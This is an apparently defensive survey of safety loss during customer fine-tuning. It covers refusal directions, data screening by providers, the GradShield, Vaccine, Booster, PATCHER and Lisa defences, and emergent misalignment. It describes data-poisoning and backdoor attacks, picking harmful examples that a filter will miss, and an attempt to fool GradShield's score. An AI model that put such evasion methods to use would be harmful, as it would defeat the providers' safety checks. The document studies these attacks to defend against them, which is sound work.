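In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated the refusal direction at intervals while fine-tuning three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction drifted steadily from its starting point, changing most early in training, often within the first epoch. They then added a penalty on moving the activations along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance, while a strong one made the model safer still but worse at the task.

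Du and colleagues used a penalty to reduce drift in the refusal direction, and safety improved. This makes that drift a likelier cause of harm than the general embedding drift that Huang and colleagues measured. But the penalty also restricts the activations in other ways, so we can't conclude that reducing this drift alone improved safety.

Repairing the direction gives a similar result. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) added the original refusal direction back into the weights of a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had been fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a string of optimised characters to a harmful request, fell from 31 to 4.

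A single direction does not account for every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests. The safety direction matters most for harmful fine-tuning, and there is fairly good evidence that it is the main control on refusals of harmful requests.

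### Are there safety weights?

If refusals depended on a small set of weights, a provider could freeze those weights and train the rest on the customer's data. The evidence for such a set is much weaker than for a refusal direction.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified the neurons that contributed most to safety. Removing a small fraction of such safety-critical parts makes a model comply with harmful requests, so they are necessary for refusing. But freezing them isn't enough to protect refusals. During fine-tuning on Alpaca, freezing preserved safety only when the fine-tuning file had ten examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. Training may create new pathways that bypass the frozen parts.

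In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods for locating safety weights select the same weights when used with ten different sets of harmful requests. They could not reproduce one method's original result. For most of the other methods, between 28% and 72% of the selected weights were common to all ten sets. Excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks reduced the overlap, in one case from 29% to 18%.

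Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tried to separate harm from skill after training. They fine-tuned models on data that was 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions in which alignment had originally moved the weights. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much and lowered maths ability less, so the alignment directions seem to matter for learning in general.

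These results are compatible with a single refusal direction in the activations. Activations depend on all the weights in earlier layers, so thousands of weights that also serve other purposes could together produce one clear signal. A provider may be able to monitor that signal even if it can't freeze the weights that produce it.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why avoiding sensitive weights at the start of training may not be enough. In this theory, safety is sensitive to movement of the weights in a few directions. Even if the customer's task at first moves the weights at right angles to all of them, the gradient changes as the weights move, so the path can curve towards a sensitive direction. Under the theory's assumptions, the distance moved in that direction grows at least with the square of training time t, and the loss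 of alignment grows with the square of that distance. The loss therefore grows at least with t⁴, and at that rate doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

Their experiments support parts of the theory. In the models they tested, safety was most sensitive to a small number of directions. When they updated all the weights, datasets that did more harm generally moved the model further along those directions. This is a correlation, however, and it did not hold clearly for LoRA.

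The t⁴ law also fits poorly with Cao and colleagues' runs on harmless data. Damage that grew with t⁴ would start slowly and then speed up, but in these runs compliance typically rose faster in the first 25 steps than over the rest of training. The law could still hold over the first few steps, because it applies only near the start of training and predicts a loss, which compliance need not follow closely.

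## Screening the uploaded data

A provider that cannot freeze the weights responsible for its model's refusals can still try to keep harmful examples out of training, usually by checking the customer's file before fine-tuning starts.

### How providers check a file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how Microsoft screens training data for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft automatically searches each file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails before training begins. Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm it found, asks for corrected data, and does not charge for the failed job. It also tests the finished model before deployment.

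Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft allows some companies to loosen the content filters on models they deploy, but those settings do not affect the check of the training data.

OpenAI has published less about its own check. In August 2023, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* announced that training data would go through the company's Moderation API, which developers can also use to classify text, and a second moderation system built on GPT-4. OpenAI's current guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories for testing the finished model but gives no categories or thresholds for screening training files. According to Huang and colleagues, Google also filters customers' files, and filtering has made the earliest attacks, which used openly harmful examples, much less effective.

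A check's categories limit what it can find. The appliance firm's chat about bypassing a flame sensor isn't violent, sexual, hateful or related to self-harm. A filter for only those four categories might well pass it, although the advice could cause a gas explosion.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

A filter makes mistakes even within the categories it covers. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model from the BeaverTails team and found that it classified 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and 3.64% of harmless examples as harmful.

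Suppose a provider uses this model to delete poisoned samples from a file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1. Of the 100 poisoned samples, about 92 go and 8 stay. Of the 900 good examples, the provider loses about 33. That leaves 875 examples, of which just under 0.9% are poisoned. In general, the share after filtering is

p′ = 0.0771p / (0.0771p + 0.9636(1 − p))

The size of the file doesn't appear in this formula, but it does determine how many poisoned samples get through.

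| | 1,000 examples, p = 10% | 10,000 examples, p = 10% | 1,000 examples, p = 1% | 1,000 examples, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples removed | 92 | 923 | 9 | 0 |
| Poisoned samples left | 8 | 77 | 1 | 0 |
| Good examples removed | 33 | 328 | 36 | 36 |
| Share poisoned after filtering | 0.88% | 0.88% | 0.08% | 0 |

The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The 77 left in the larger file could therefore be enough for a similar backdoor, but the 8 left in the smaller file probably would not be.

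A provider cannot treat every flag as proof of poison. In the table, at p = 1%, the filter flags about 45 examples, and 36 of them are good. Even a clean file of 50 examples has about an 84% chance of at least one false flag. A stricter standard for what counts as harmful would reduce false flags but let more poison through.

The lost examples are also unlikely to be a random sample. In the appliance firm's file, good chats about gas leaks, burns and sharp blades are the most likely to trigger a false alarm. Some of them will contain the staff's most careful safety advice, which the firm would particularly want its assistant to learn.

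### Why the error rates are optimistic

The calculation treats each poisoned sample as having the same 7.71% chance of passing the filter. On that assumption, filtering is a serious obstacle, because an attacker who wanted 10% of the data to be poisoned after filtering would have to upload a file that was about 58% poison.

The filter's error rate of 7.71% is an average over harmful examples that nobody picked with the filter in mind, so it is a poor guide to how the filter handles examples chosen because they pass. Suppose a customer has 1,300 harmful examples. The filter would miss about 100 of them, and if he uploads only those, it catches none. Huang and colleagues report in their survey that published attacks have passed commercial providers' filters.

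Errors can also cluster without malice. If a contractor's bad answers all concern the same topic and the filter works poorly on that topic, it may miss all of them. The average rate would then badly understate the risk for this customer and overstate it for most others.

A malicious customer needs to know how the filter will classify examples in order to select ones that pass. The provider therefore has a reason to keep its filter secret and to explain rejections as little as possible, even though an honest customer needs this information to repair a rejected file.

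### Complaints about rejected files

Customers' complaints suggest that false alarms disrupt honest work. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an academic who studies political discourse describes trying to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on data that included political debate and some crude language. OpenAI rejected the file, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. The support team recommended removing the offending posts, but that would have made the new model's results incomparable with the old ones. A public benchmark of political posts from Twitter produced the same error.

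Another customer in the thread ran 900 examples through the Moderation API and deleted the 17 it flagged, but still could not train on the rest. Seventeen flags are not a sign of a bad file, because a filter with a false-alarm rate of 3.64% would flag about 33 examples in a clean file of that size.

Several others found that the public moderation tool did not predict whether a fine-tuning job would be blocked. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user had checked a file for GPT-4.1 mini at a threshold of 0.001, far stricter than usual. The tool flagged nothing, but the job still failed. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer asks whether OpenAI adds up the risk across all the examples and applies a hidden limit to the total, but nobody answers. The forum's list of *fine tuning problems* shows the latest activity in these two threads as October and August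 2025, respectively. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a user complains that OpenAI had begun to block data it had accepted before.

Microsoft's customers describe the same mismatch. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports that Microsoft's check found violence in a GPT-4o fine-tuning file that had passed OpenAI's tool. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a file that failed Microsoft's check with a count of 70 for violence. The organisation was building a classifier and could not remove the flagged examples because the task required them. It already had permission to modify the filters on its deployed models.

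These are anecdotes and cannot establish a rate. People whose files pass have no reason to post, and outsiders cannot read the rejected files to judge whether the provider was right. The anecdotes are better evidence that the checks on training files differ from the public moderation tool. That difference makes it harder for a malicious customer to test examples without uploading them, though he can still learn something from each rejection.

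Ayala's complaint also points to a weakness in the whole approach. Training a model on a violent message labelled "violent" teaches it to recognise violence, which is a useful skill. A filter that checks only content cannot distinguish this example from one that teaches the model to make threats.

### Judging an example by its effect

A provider can instead estimate how training on an example would affect the model's refusals. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter of this kind for fine-tuning services. Ideally, the filter would compare the safety of a model trained with the example to that of one trained without it. Doing this for each of 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 extra training runs, so *GradShield* estimates the difference from gradients.

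The screening method starts with a simple safety score, S. Given a harmful prompt, the aligned model assigns raw scores to two possible first words of its answer. "I" usually begins a refusal, as in "I cannot", while "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer. S is the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure". If the model gives "I" a score of 9 and "Sure" a score of 4, S is 5.

They then calculate how training on each of the customer's examples would change S:

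FIHS(x) = g(∇L(θ₀, x)) · ∇S(θ₀)

Here L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on example x, θ₀ stands for the aligned model's weights, and g is the adjustment that the training algorithm makes to a gradient before using it. FIHS stands for "finetuning implicit harmfulness score". Because training moves the weights against the gradient of L, a positive FIHS means training on the example would lower S. A poisoned sample that moved the two scores from 9 and 4 to 8.9 and 4.2 would reduce S from 5 to 4.7 and get a positive FIHS. An example that moved neither score would get an FIHS of zero, even if its text were offensive.

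The choice of words fits the evidence that alignment is shallow. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first word for every harmful prompt in two Llama models, and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. During training on harmful data, "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B.

One harmful prompt is enough to calculate the score. Hu and colleagues scored 500 examples with each of ten prompts, and the scores from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. A proof supports using the gradient as an estimate of the ideal comparison, provided the learning rate is small and constant. However, the method calculates every score from the weights at the start of training and ignores how the gradients change later, which the proof does not cover.

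### Choosing the cut-off

A provider still has to decide what score is too high, and the right cut-off varies from file to file. GradShield finds a cut-off by trial. It first fine-tunes the model on the whole file and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it and the provider doesn't filter the file.

If the model fails, the provider calculates the FIHS of every example and fits both a single bell curve and a mixture of two bell curves to the scores. The single curve suits a file of similar examples, while the mixture suits a file that contains a harmless group and a harmful one. If the mixture fits much better, the provider sets the cut-off at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, the provider sets it two standard deviations above the average, which would remove about 23 of every 1,000 examples if the scores followed a bell curve exactly.

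The provider deletes every example above the cut-off, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the aligned model on the rest, and tests both its safety and its performance on the customer's task. If the new model is still unsafe, the provider fits the curves again to the remaining examples and lowers the cut-off. If it is safe but performs poorly on the task, the provider raises the cut-off to restore some examples. Each attempt narrows the range of possible cut-offs, and the provider rejects the job if none works within a set number of attempts.

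Calculating the scores takes about as long as one epoch of training, so Hu and colleagues put the extra computation at 25% for a four-epoch job. That figure leaves out the repeated training. A poisoned file needs four epochs for the first attempt, the equivalent of one for scoring, and four more to train on the filtered file. The total is nine epochs, more than double the original job, even if the first search succeeds. A second search brings it to 13. A clean file needs almost no extra computation if the model passes the first safety test, but a benign file can also weaken refusals, and an honest customer's job might then go through the whole process.

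### How well GradShield worked

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. They then asked the model 100 harmful questions. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

There were three kinds of harmful data: harmful questions with compliant answers, data from Anthropic's collection of attacks on language models, and the "obedient agent" data from the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. The "obedient agent" data contains no harmful requests, and a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) about those experiments notes that moderation tools did not flag such examples.

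| Harmful data | No filter | OpenAI's Moderation API | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Anthropic's collection | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, nearly matched GradShield on openly harmful questions and answers, so content filters can work well on the kind of data they were built for. Llama Guard did much worse on the obedient-agent data, where its results also varied widely between runs. GradShield did well on both and hardly affected the quality of the summaries. But with 100 test questions, a 1% rate is one answer, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

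Filtering the obedient-agent data with OpenAI's tool cut attack success from 75% to 29%, even though the tool gave these examples scores much like those it gave harmless data. The filter may have removed a few especially influential examples.

Filters that judge examples by their effect can still fail. SEAL, an earlier method that learns which examples damage safety most, left attack success at 98% on the harmful questions and answers, the same as with no filter. Hu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than competing ones.

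They also varied the proportion of harmful questions and answers in a file of 1,000 examples.

| Poison ratio | No filter | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | – |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

One search was enough when up to 30% of the data was poisoned, and two were enough at 50% and 70%. At 90%, the first search achieved almost nothing, probably because the poisoned samples dominated the fitted curves and the cut-off fell among them. The second reduced attack success from the original 97% to 25%, so one harmful question in four still got an answer without a refusal phrase. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that GradShield consistently keeps the rate below 6%. The failure matters little in practice, because a provider that found 900 harmful examples in a file of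 1,000 would do better to refuse the job than to filter the file.

The lack of tests at low poisoning ratios is a more important gap. The smallest share of poisoned data tested was about 9%, far more than a malicious customer would need to risk uploading. With 10 poisoned samples in 1,000, the harmful group might be too small for a mixture of two curves to fit clearly better than a single curve.

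GradShield also depends on the safety test that decides whether to filter the data. Hu and colleagues assume that this test is accurate, and they exclude from their scope backdoors and encoded data, which can make an unsafe model look safe. A model with a backdoor would probably pass the test, and the provider would hand it over without calculating any scores.

The model used for scoring must be well aligned. When Hu and colleagues scored a file with a copy of the model already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped separating good examples from bad ones, and models trained on the filtered file became highly harmful. This matters for services that let customers start a new job from a previously fine-tuned model. A provider could score every file with its original aligned model, although those scores might be less accurate for a model whose weights have changed.

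The GradShield paper reports one attempt to mislead the score, which changed the harmful answers to begin with "I" instead of "Sure". GradShield still reduced attack success from 100% to 7%. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker who knew the method would try more than one change.

### Harm that does not look harmful

Content filters look for text that would be harmful to read. They do not usually check whether code is secure or medical advice is correct, and Huang and colleagues point out that coding data naturally gets past moderation. Training on such errors can affect more than a model's performance on the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws and found that this can cause broad misbehaviour, which they named emergent misalignment.

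Researchers usually measure the effect by asking a model open-ended questions and having a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. In one common version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that nonsense isn't counted.

Emergent misalignment seems to need a much larger share of bad data than the loss of refusals does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments on files of 6,000 examples that mixed secure code with insecure code, or correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice. Misaligned answers appeared when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, which is 1,500 to 4,500 examples. Harmful questions and answers clearly raised harmfulness scores at only 5% of a file. Because the files in the emergent misalignment experiments were all the same size, the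 threshold could be a share of the data or a number of bad examples.

The researchers identified a pattern in the model's activations, which they call a persona feature, that helps control emergent misalignment. This feature became active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. A provider that checked only the model's answers would have missed this change.

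The threshold also depends on the questions. Dubiński and colleagues tested mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chats with a coding-style system prompt, and on certain questions GPT-4o became less misaligned as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o on average, giving misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%. The coding prompt had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice.

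Some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment may have little to do with bad data. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. Each model answered eight questions 150 times each. A model trained on scatological preferences gave 1,039 coherent answers, of which 47 (4.5%) counted as misaligned. That is about the same as the 4.0% other researchers reported for deliberately flawed code. The harmless data may have weakened the model's safeguards or its general abilities, and the results don't show which. Experiments on emergent misalignment therefore also need a harmless comparison file. The rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt are much higher than 4.5%, so this effect probably does not account for them, although the models and test conditions differ.

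To catch this kind of data by its content, a provider would need to check each example for correctness, using a security scanner for code and something like a doctor's knowledge for health advice. These checks would still miss datasets whose examples are individually harmless. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a malicious customer's dataset can look completely innocuous and still produce a model that seems safe until it receives a trigger only the customer knows.

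A filter based on how data affects the model might do better with insecure code, since *Follow the Gradient* found that the gradients of such code can align with those of unrelated harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues did not test GradShield on insecure code. Their score measures only how readily a model begins to comply with a harmful request, but a model with emergent misalignment can give a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

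## Changing the provider's training

Because filters miss some poisoned samples, researchers have also looked for training methods that reduce the damage from those samples. A provider can change the alignment stage, so that every customer starts from a model that is more resistant to poisoned data, or it can change the customer's fine-tuning run.

Hardening the aligned model adds little training time per customer. In the *Booster* experiments by Huang and colleagues, ordinary alignment took 0.54 hours and hardened alignment took 1.86, while a customer's fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours after either. If 1,000 customers each run one job, the extra 1.32 hours come to less than five seconds per job. A method that doubled the length of every job would have added more total time by the fourteenth customer.

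The drawback is that the provider has to harden the model before it knows what anyone will upload. Changing the customer's fine-tuning run instead adds overhead to every job, but it lets the provider respond to the examples in the uploaded file. This approach also suits companies that host models they did not align.

### Vaccine and Booster

The two best-known methods for hardening a model date from 2024. Later researchers built on both, but the methods are now mainly of historical interest because, on newer models, each has sometimes left the customer's copy more harmful than ordinary alignment did.

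Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, started from their finding that harmful data shifts the model's internal representations. They reasoned that a model trained to refuse even when something disturbs its representations should be less affected by a customer's file. Their alignment stage solves

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here w are the weights, xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is a refusal, and L is the ordinary loss on that refusal. The perturbation ε is a set of numbers added to the output of every layer, and ρ limits its total size. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most weakens the refusals, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to produce refusals despite it.

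Solving the inner problem exactly would be too slow, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line near the current representations. The worst perturbation of layer l is then

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output and ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. Suppose a model had two layers with one output number each, and the gradients were 0.3 and 0.4. Their combined length is 0.5. With ρ = 2 the perturbations are 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss rises by about 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.

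Each training step therefore needs two passes through the model. The first pass calculates g on a batch of refusals. The second runs the same batch with the perturbations added, and the provider uses the gradient from this pass to update the weights.

Vaccine needs no data beyond the refusals the provider already has. Its second pass roughly doubles the alignment time, to 1.06 hours in the *Booster* experiments. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticizes the memory Vaccine needs to store gradients and perturbations for every layer, and perturbs only selected layers to reduce it. In the *Booster* experiments, however, Vaccine used only slightly more memory than ordinary alignment, 50.5 GB compared with 49.3 GB. Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points and accuracy on the customer's task by at most 1.8 points.

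Vaccine's perturbations come from refusals alone, so they need not resemble the changes that harmful data produces. Booster simulates those changes directly, using a set of harmful answers. It minimises

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length α, so the bracket measures how much that step would help an attacker. The number λ sets how heavily this counts. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6 and λ is 5, the penalty is 2.0. At weights where the same step lowers it only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.5.

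One Booster training step needs three gradients. The provider calculates ∇f on a batch of refusals and ∇h on a batch of harmful answers. It then moves the weights a distance α in the direction that lowers h, to a point w′, and calculates ∇h again there. Finally it returns to w and makes the real update:

w ← w − η [ ∇f(w) + λ (∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)) ]

An exact update would also account for how w′ changes with w. Huang and colleagues leave this out because it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

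They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of film reviews mixed with harmful data and measured these harmful scores.

| Poison ratio | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Booster's accuracy stayed between 92% and 94%. On the clean file it was 92.9%, compared with 81.5% after ordinary alignment. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment had overfitted the model to refusing, so that it refused some harmless requests.

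Booster's protection weakens as the attack gets longer. With p held at 10%, enlarging the file from 1,000 examples to 2,500 raised its harmful score from 8.3 to 50.9. The larger file contained 250 poisoned samples and took two and a half times as many steps. Booster also helped little on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where its harmful score was 36.7, compared with 40.7 for ordinary alignment. That job had only 700 examples but ran for 100 epochs. The appliance firm's chats are closer to general instructions than to film reviews, although a real provider would be unlikely to train on them for so long.

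Booster depends on its settings too. Its harmful score was 5.2 with λ = 20 but 77.2 with λ = 100, far worse than with no defence. The amount of harmful data used to simulate the attack matters less, as long as there is enough. Fifty harmful answers gave a score of 5.1, whereas 20 gave 54.0.

### A longer simulated attack

Booster simulates a single step, while a real fine-tuning job may take thousands. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which simulates hundreds of steps. PATCHER is designed for open-weight models, whose attackers can retrain every weight.

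PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. The provider copies the current model and trains the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps. Subtracting the original weights θ from the copy's weights gives the attack vector δ, which is the total change the attack made. The provider then returns to the original model and trains it on refusals for 1,000 steps, using the loss

L(θ) = ½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

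L_safe is the ordinary loss on refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse even with the attack's damage added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse without that damage. After 1,000 steps, the provider runs a new attack on the improved model. The main experiments used 15 rounds.

Reusing δ makes this computationally feasible. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack before every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps.

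The researchers also offer a theoretical argument for long attacks and for reuse. The gradient that PATCHER follows only approximates the one that would best prepare the model for a real attack. Let T be the number of steps in the real attack and T′ the number in the simulation. For a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

η [ M₋T + M₊G(T − T′) ]

where M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits the ratio of their sizes. The bound shrinks as T′ approaches T. Reusing one attack vector for k steps adds a term of about η²M₋M₊Tk, which is small because η is squared. The proof assumes that the attacker trains on the same data as the simulation, which a provider cannot count on.

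Reusing the vector did more harm in practice than the formula might suggest. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% when the researchers renewed the vector every 200 steps to 11.0% when they renewed it every 500 and 18.2% every 1,000.

In the main test of PATCHER, Qwen2.5-1.5B was aligned, then all its weights were trained for 2,000 steps on 800 maths problems and 200 harmful examples. Qwen3-Max judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests. After ordinary alignment, the attack success rate was 56.0% on AdvBench, 38.8% on BeaverTails and 58.6% on HEx-PHI. With PATCHER, the rates were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%.

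Averaged over the poison ratios (p) tested, PATCHER cut the success rate by 59.0% on AdvBench, 44.0% on BeaverTails and 48.2% on HEx-PHI, relative to ordinary alignment. It clearly strengthened the model for p between 0.05 and 0.5. As p rose from 0 to 0.2, harm increased more gradually with PATCHER than with the other defences.

These reductions may be overstated, because they depend on which model judges the answers. The researchers had four other models judge the answers from the main test. The table gives the average success rate over the three sets of requests.

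| Judge | Ordinary alignment | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER is better according to every judge, but the reduction is 59% with Qwen3-Max as the judge and between 22% and 27% with the others. A student labelled 650 answers by hand and found 137 harmful, including 108 of the 139 that Qwen3-Max had labelled harmful. This is some support for Qwen3-Max, but one person's labels cannot settle a disagreement this large.

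The LoRA results matter most to a fine-tuning service, and they show little benefit from PATCHER. At rank 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack hardly worked on any model except the one aligned with Vaccine. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it succeeded 67.5% of the time after ordinary alignment and 61.0% with PATCHER. When the attacker trained all the weights with DPO before ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded 46.8% of the time after ordinary alignment and 44.6% with PATCHER, so a provider that sells preference tuning would gain almost nothing from PATCHER.

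PATCHER needs both refusals and harmful answers. It took 2.25 times as long as ordinary alignment and used 44 GB of memory instead of 35 GB. Running the attack and defence at the same time on separate processors cut the time to 1.55 times that of ordinary alignment but raised the total memory to 91 GB.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest change to the customer's run is to add some of the provider's refusals to the customer's file. Huang and colleagues cite two early methods that work this way, SafeInstr and VLGuard. VLGuard is for models that also process images.

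Suppose refusals make up a fraction s of each batch. A small training step then changes the alignment loss by roughly

ΔL_align ≈ −η [ (1 − s) ∇L_align·∇L_customer + s ‖∇L_align‖² ]

where L_customer is the loss on the customer's file, poison included. The first term can raise the alignment loss, as it does when the file contains harmful answers. The second can only lower it, because a square is never negative. The second term also grows as the model begins to forget its refusals and ∇L_align gets larger, so the added examples work hardest when the model needs them most.

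If the provider adds 100 refusals to the appliance firm's 1,000 chats, each epoch takes 10% longer, and the firm's assistant may become more reluctant to discuss drain cleaner. The provider also can't rely on mixing in refusals to stop a backdoor, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned one from files that already held as many refusals as poisoned samples.

### Lisa

A provider can train for K₁ steps on refusals and then K₂ steps on the customer's file, alternating between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. Huang and colleagues tried this before developing Lisa. With 500 steps of each, alternation lowered the harmful score by up to 4.2 points and accuracy by at most 0.69 points.

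Using half the training steps for refusals takes a lot of compute, and the benefit shrinks when the provider uses fewer steps for them. The following scores are for p = 10%.

| Steps on refusals / customer's data | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6 |

Huang and colleagues noticed that the weights moved further between switches when the split heavily favoured the customer's data. They concluded that each long stretch of training on customer data pulled the model too far from a point that suited both datasets.

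Lisa adds a penalty for moving away from the weights at the last switch. If wₜ are the weights at the start of a cycle, the provider first trains on refusals to reduce

f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

and stops after K₁ steps at weights w̃. It then trains on the customer's file for K₂ steps to reduce

h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃‖²

where h is now the loss on that file. The result is the starting point for the next cycle.

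The penalty's gradient is ρ(w − w̃), where w is the model's current weights and w̃ is its weights after the last round of safety training. The pull back towards w̃ is therefore proportional to the distance from it, and the weights stop drifting where this pull balances the gradient from the customer's data. A large ρ keeps the model close to w̃ but also limits what it can learn from the customer. The provider needs examples of refusals that it can use during every fine-tuning job, but it doesn't need harmful answers.

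Lisa's harmful score was up to 6.54 points lower than plain alternation's, and its accuracy was at most 0.43 points lower. In the later *Booster* experiments, Lisa lowered the harmful score on film reviews from 33.7 to 23.7 at p = 10% and from 61.7 to 39.1 at p = 20%, but Booster did better at both levels. On AlpacaEval, however, Lisa's harmful score was 14.3 and Booster's was 36.7, which suggests that repeating the safety training during a long job helps more than preparing the model beforehand. Lisa's AlpacaEval answers scored about four points lower for quality than answers without a defence.

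Huang and colleagues count the overhead Lisa adds to every job as a disadvantage, but in their measurements it was mostly memory. Memory use rose from 40.0 GB to 45.4 GB, while a job took 0.10 hours with or without Lisa. A less visible drawback is that, in a run of fixed length, every training step on refusals leaves one fewer for the customer's data.

### Limiting how many refusals get worse

Mixing and Lisa both try to keep the average loss on refusals low. *Beyond Average Safety* objects that a good average can hide failures.

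Suppose a provider checks a fine-tuned model on 100 refusals. The loss has fallen by 0.1 on 90 of them and risen by 0.8 on the other ten. The average change is (−9 + 8)/100 = −0.01, so the model looks slightly safer than before. But each of the ten refusals whose loss rose is now only e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45 times as probable as it was. If those ten are all about gas appliances, the appliance firm could not detect the problem from the average.

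Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit how many refusals may get worse. For each refusal i in the provider's safety data, they define the worsening as

Δᵢ(θ) = log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀) − log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where θ₀ stands for the aligned model's weights and θ for the current ones. They choose a threshold τ and a tolerated fraction α, and require that the share of refusals with Δᵢ > τ stay at or below α. A rule of this kind is called a chance constraint. Their main experiments use τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most one refusal in 20 may lose more than 0.1. In the example above, two in 20 do.

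Training cannot follow this rule directly. The share changes only when some refusal crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp:

g(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)) − α ≤ 0

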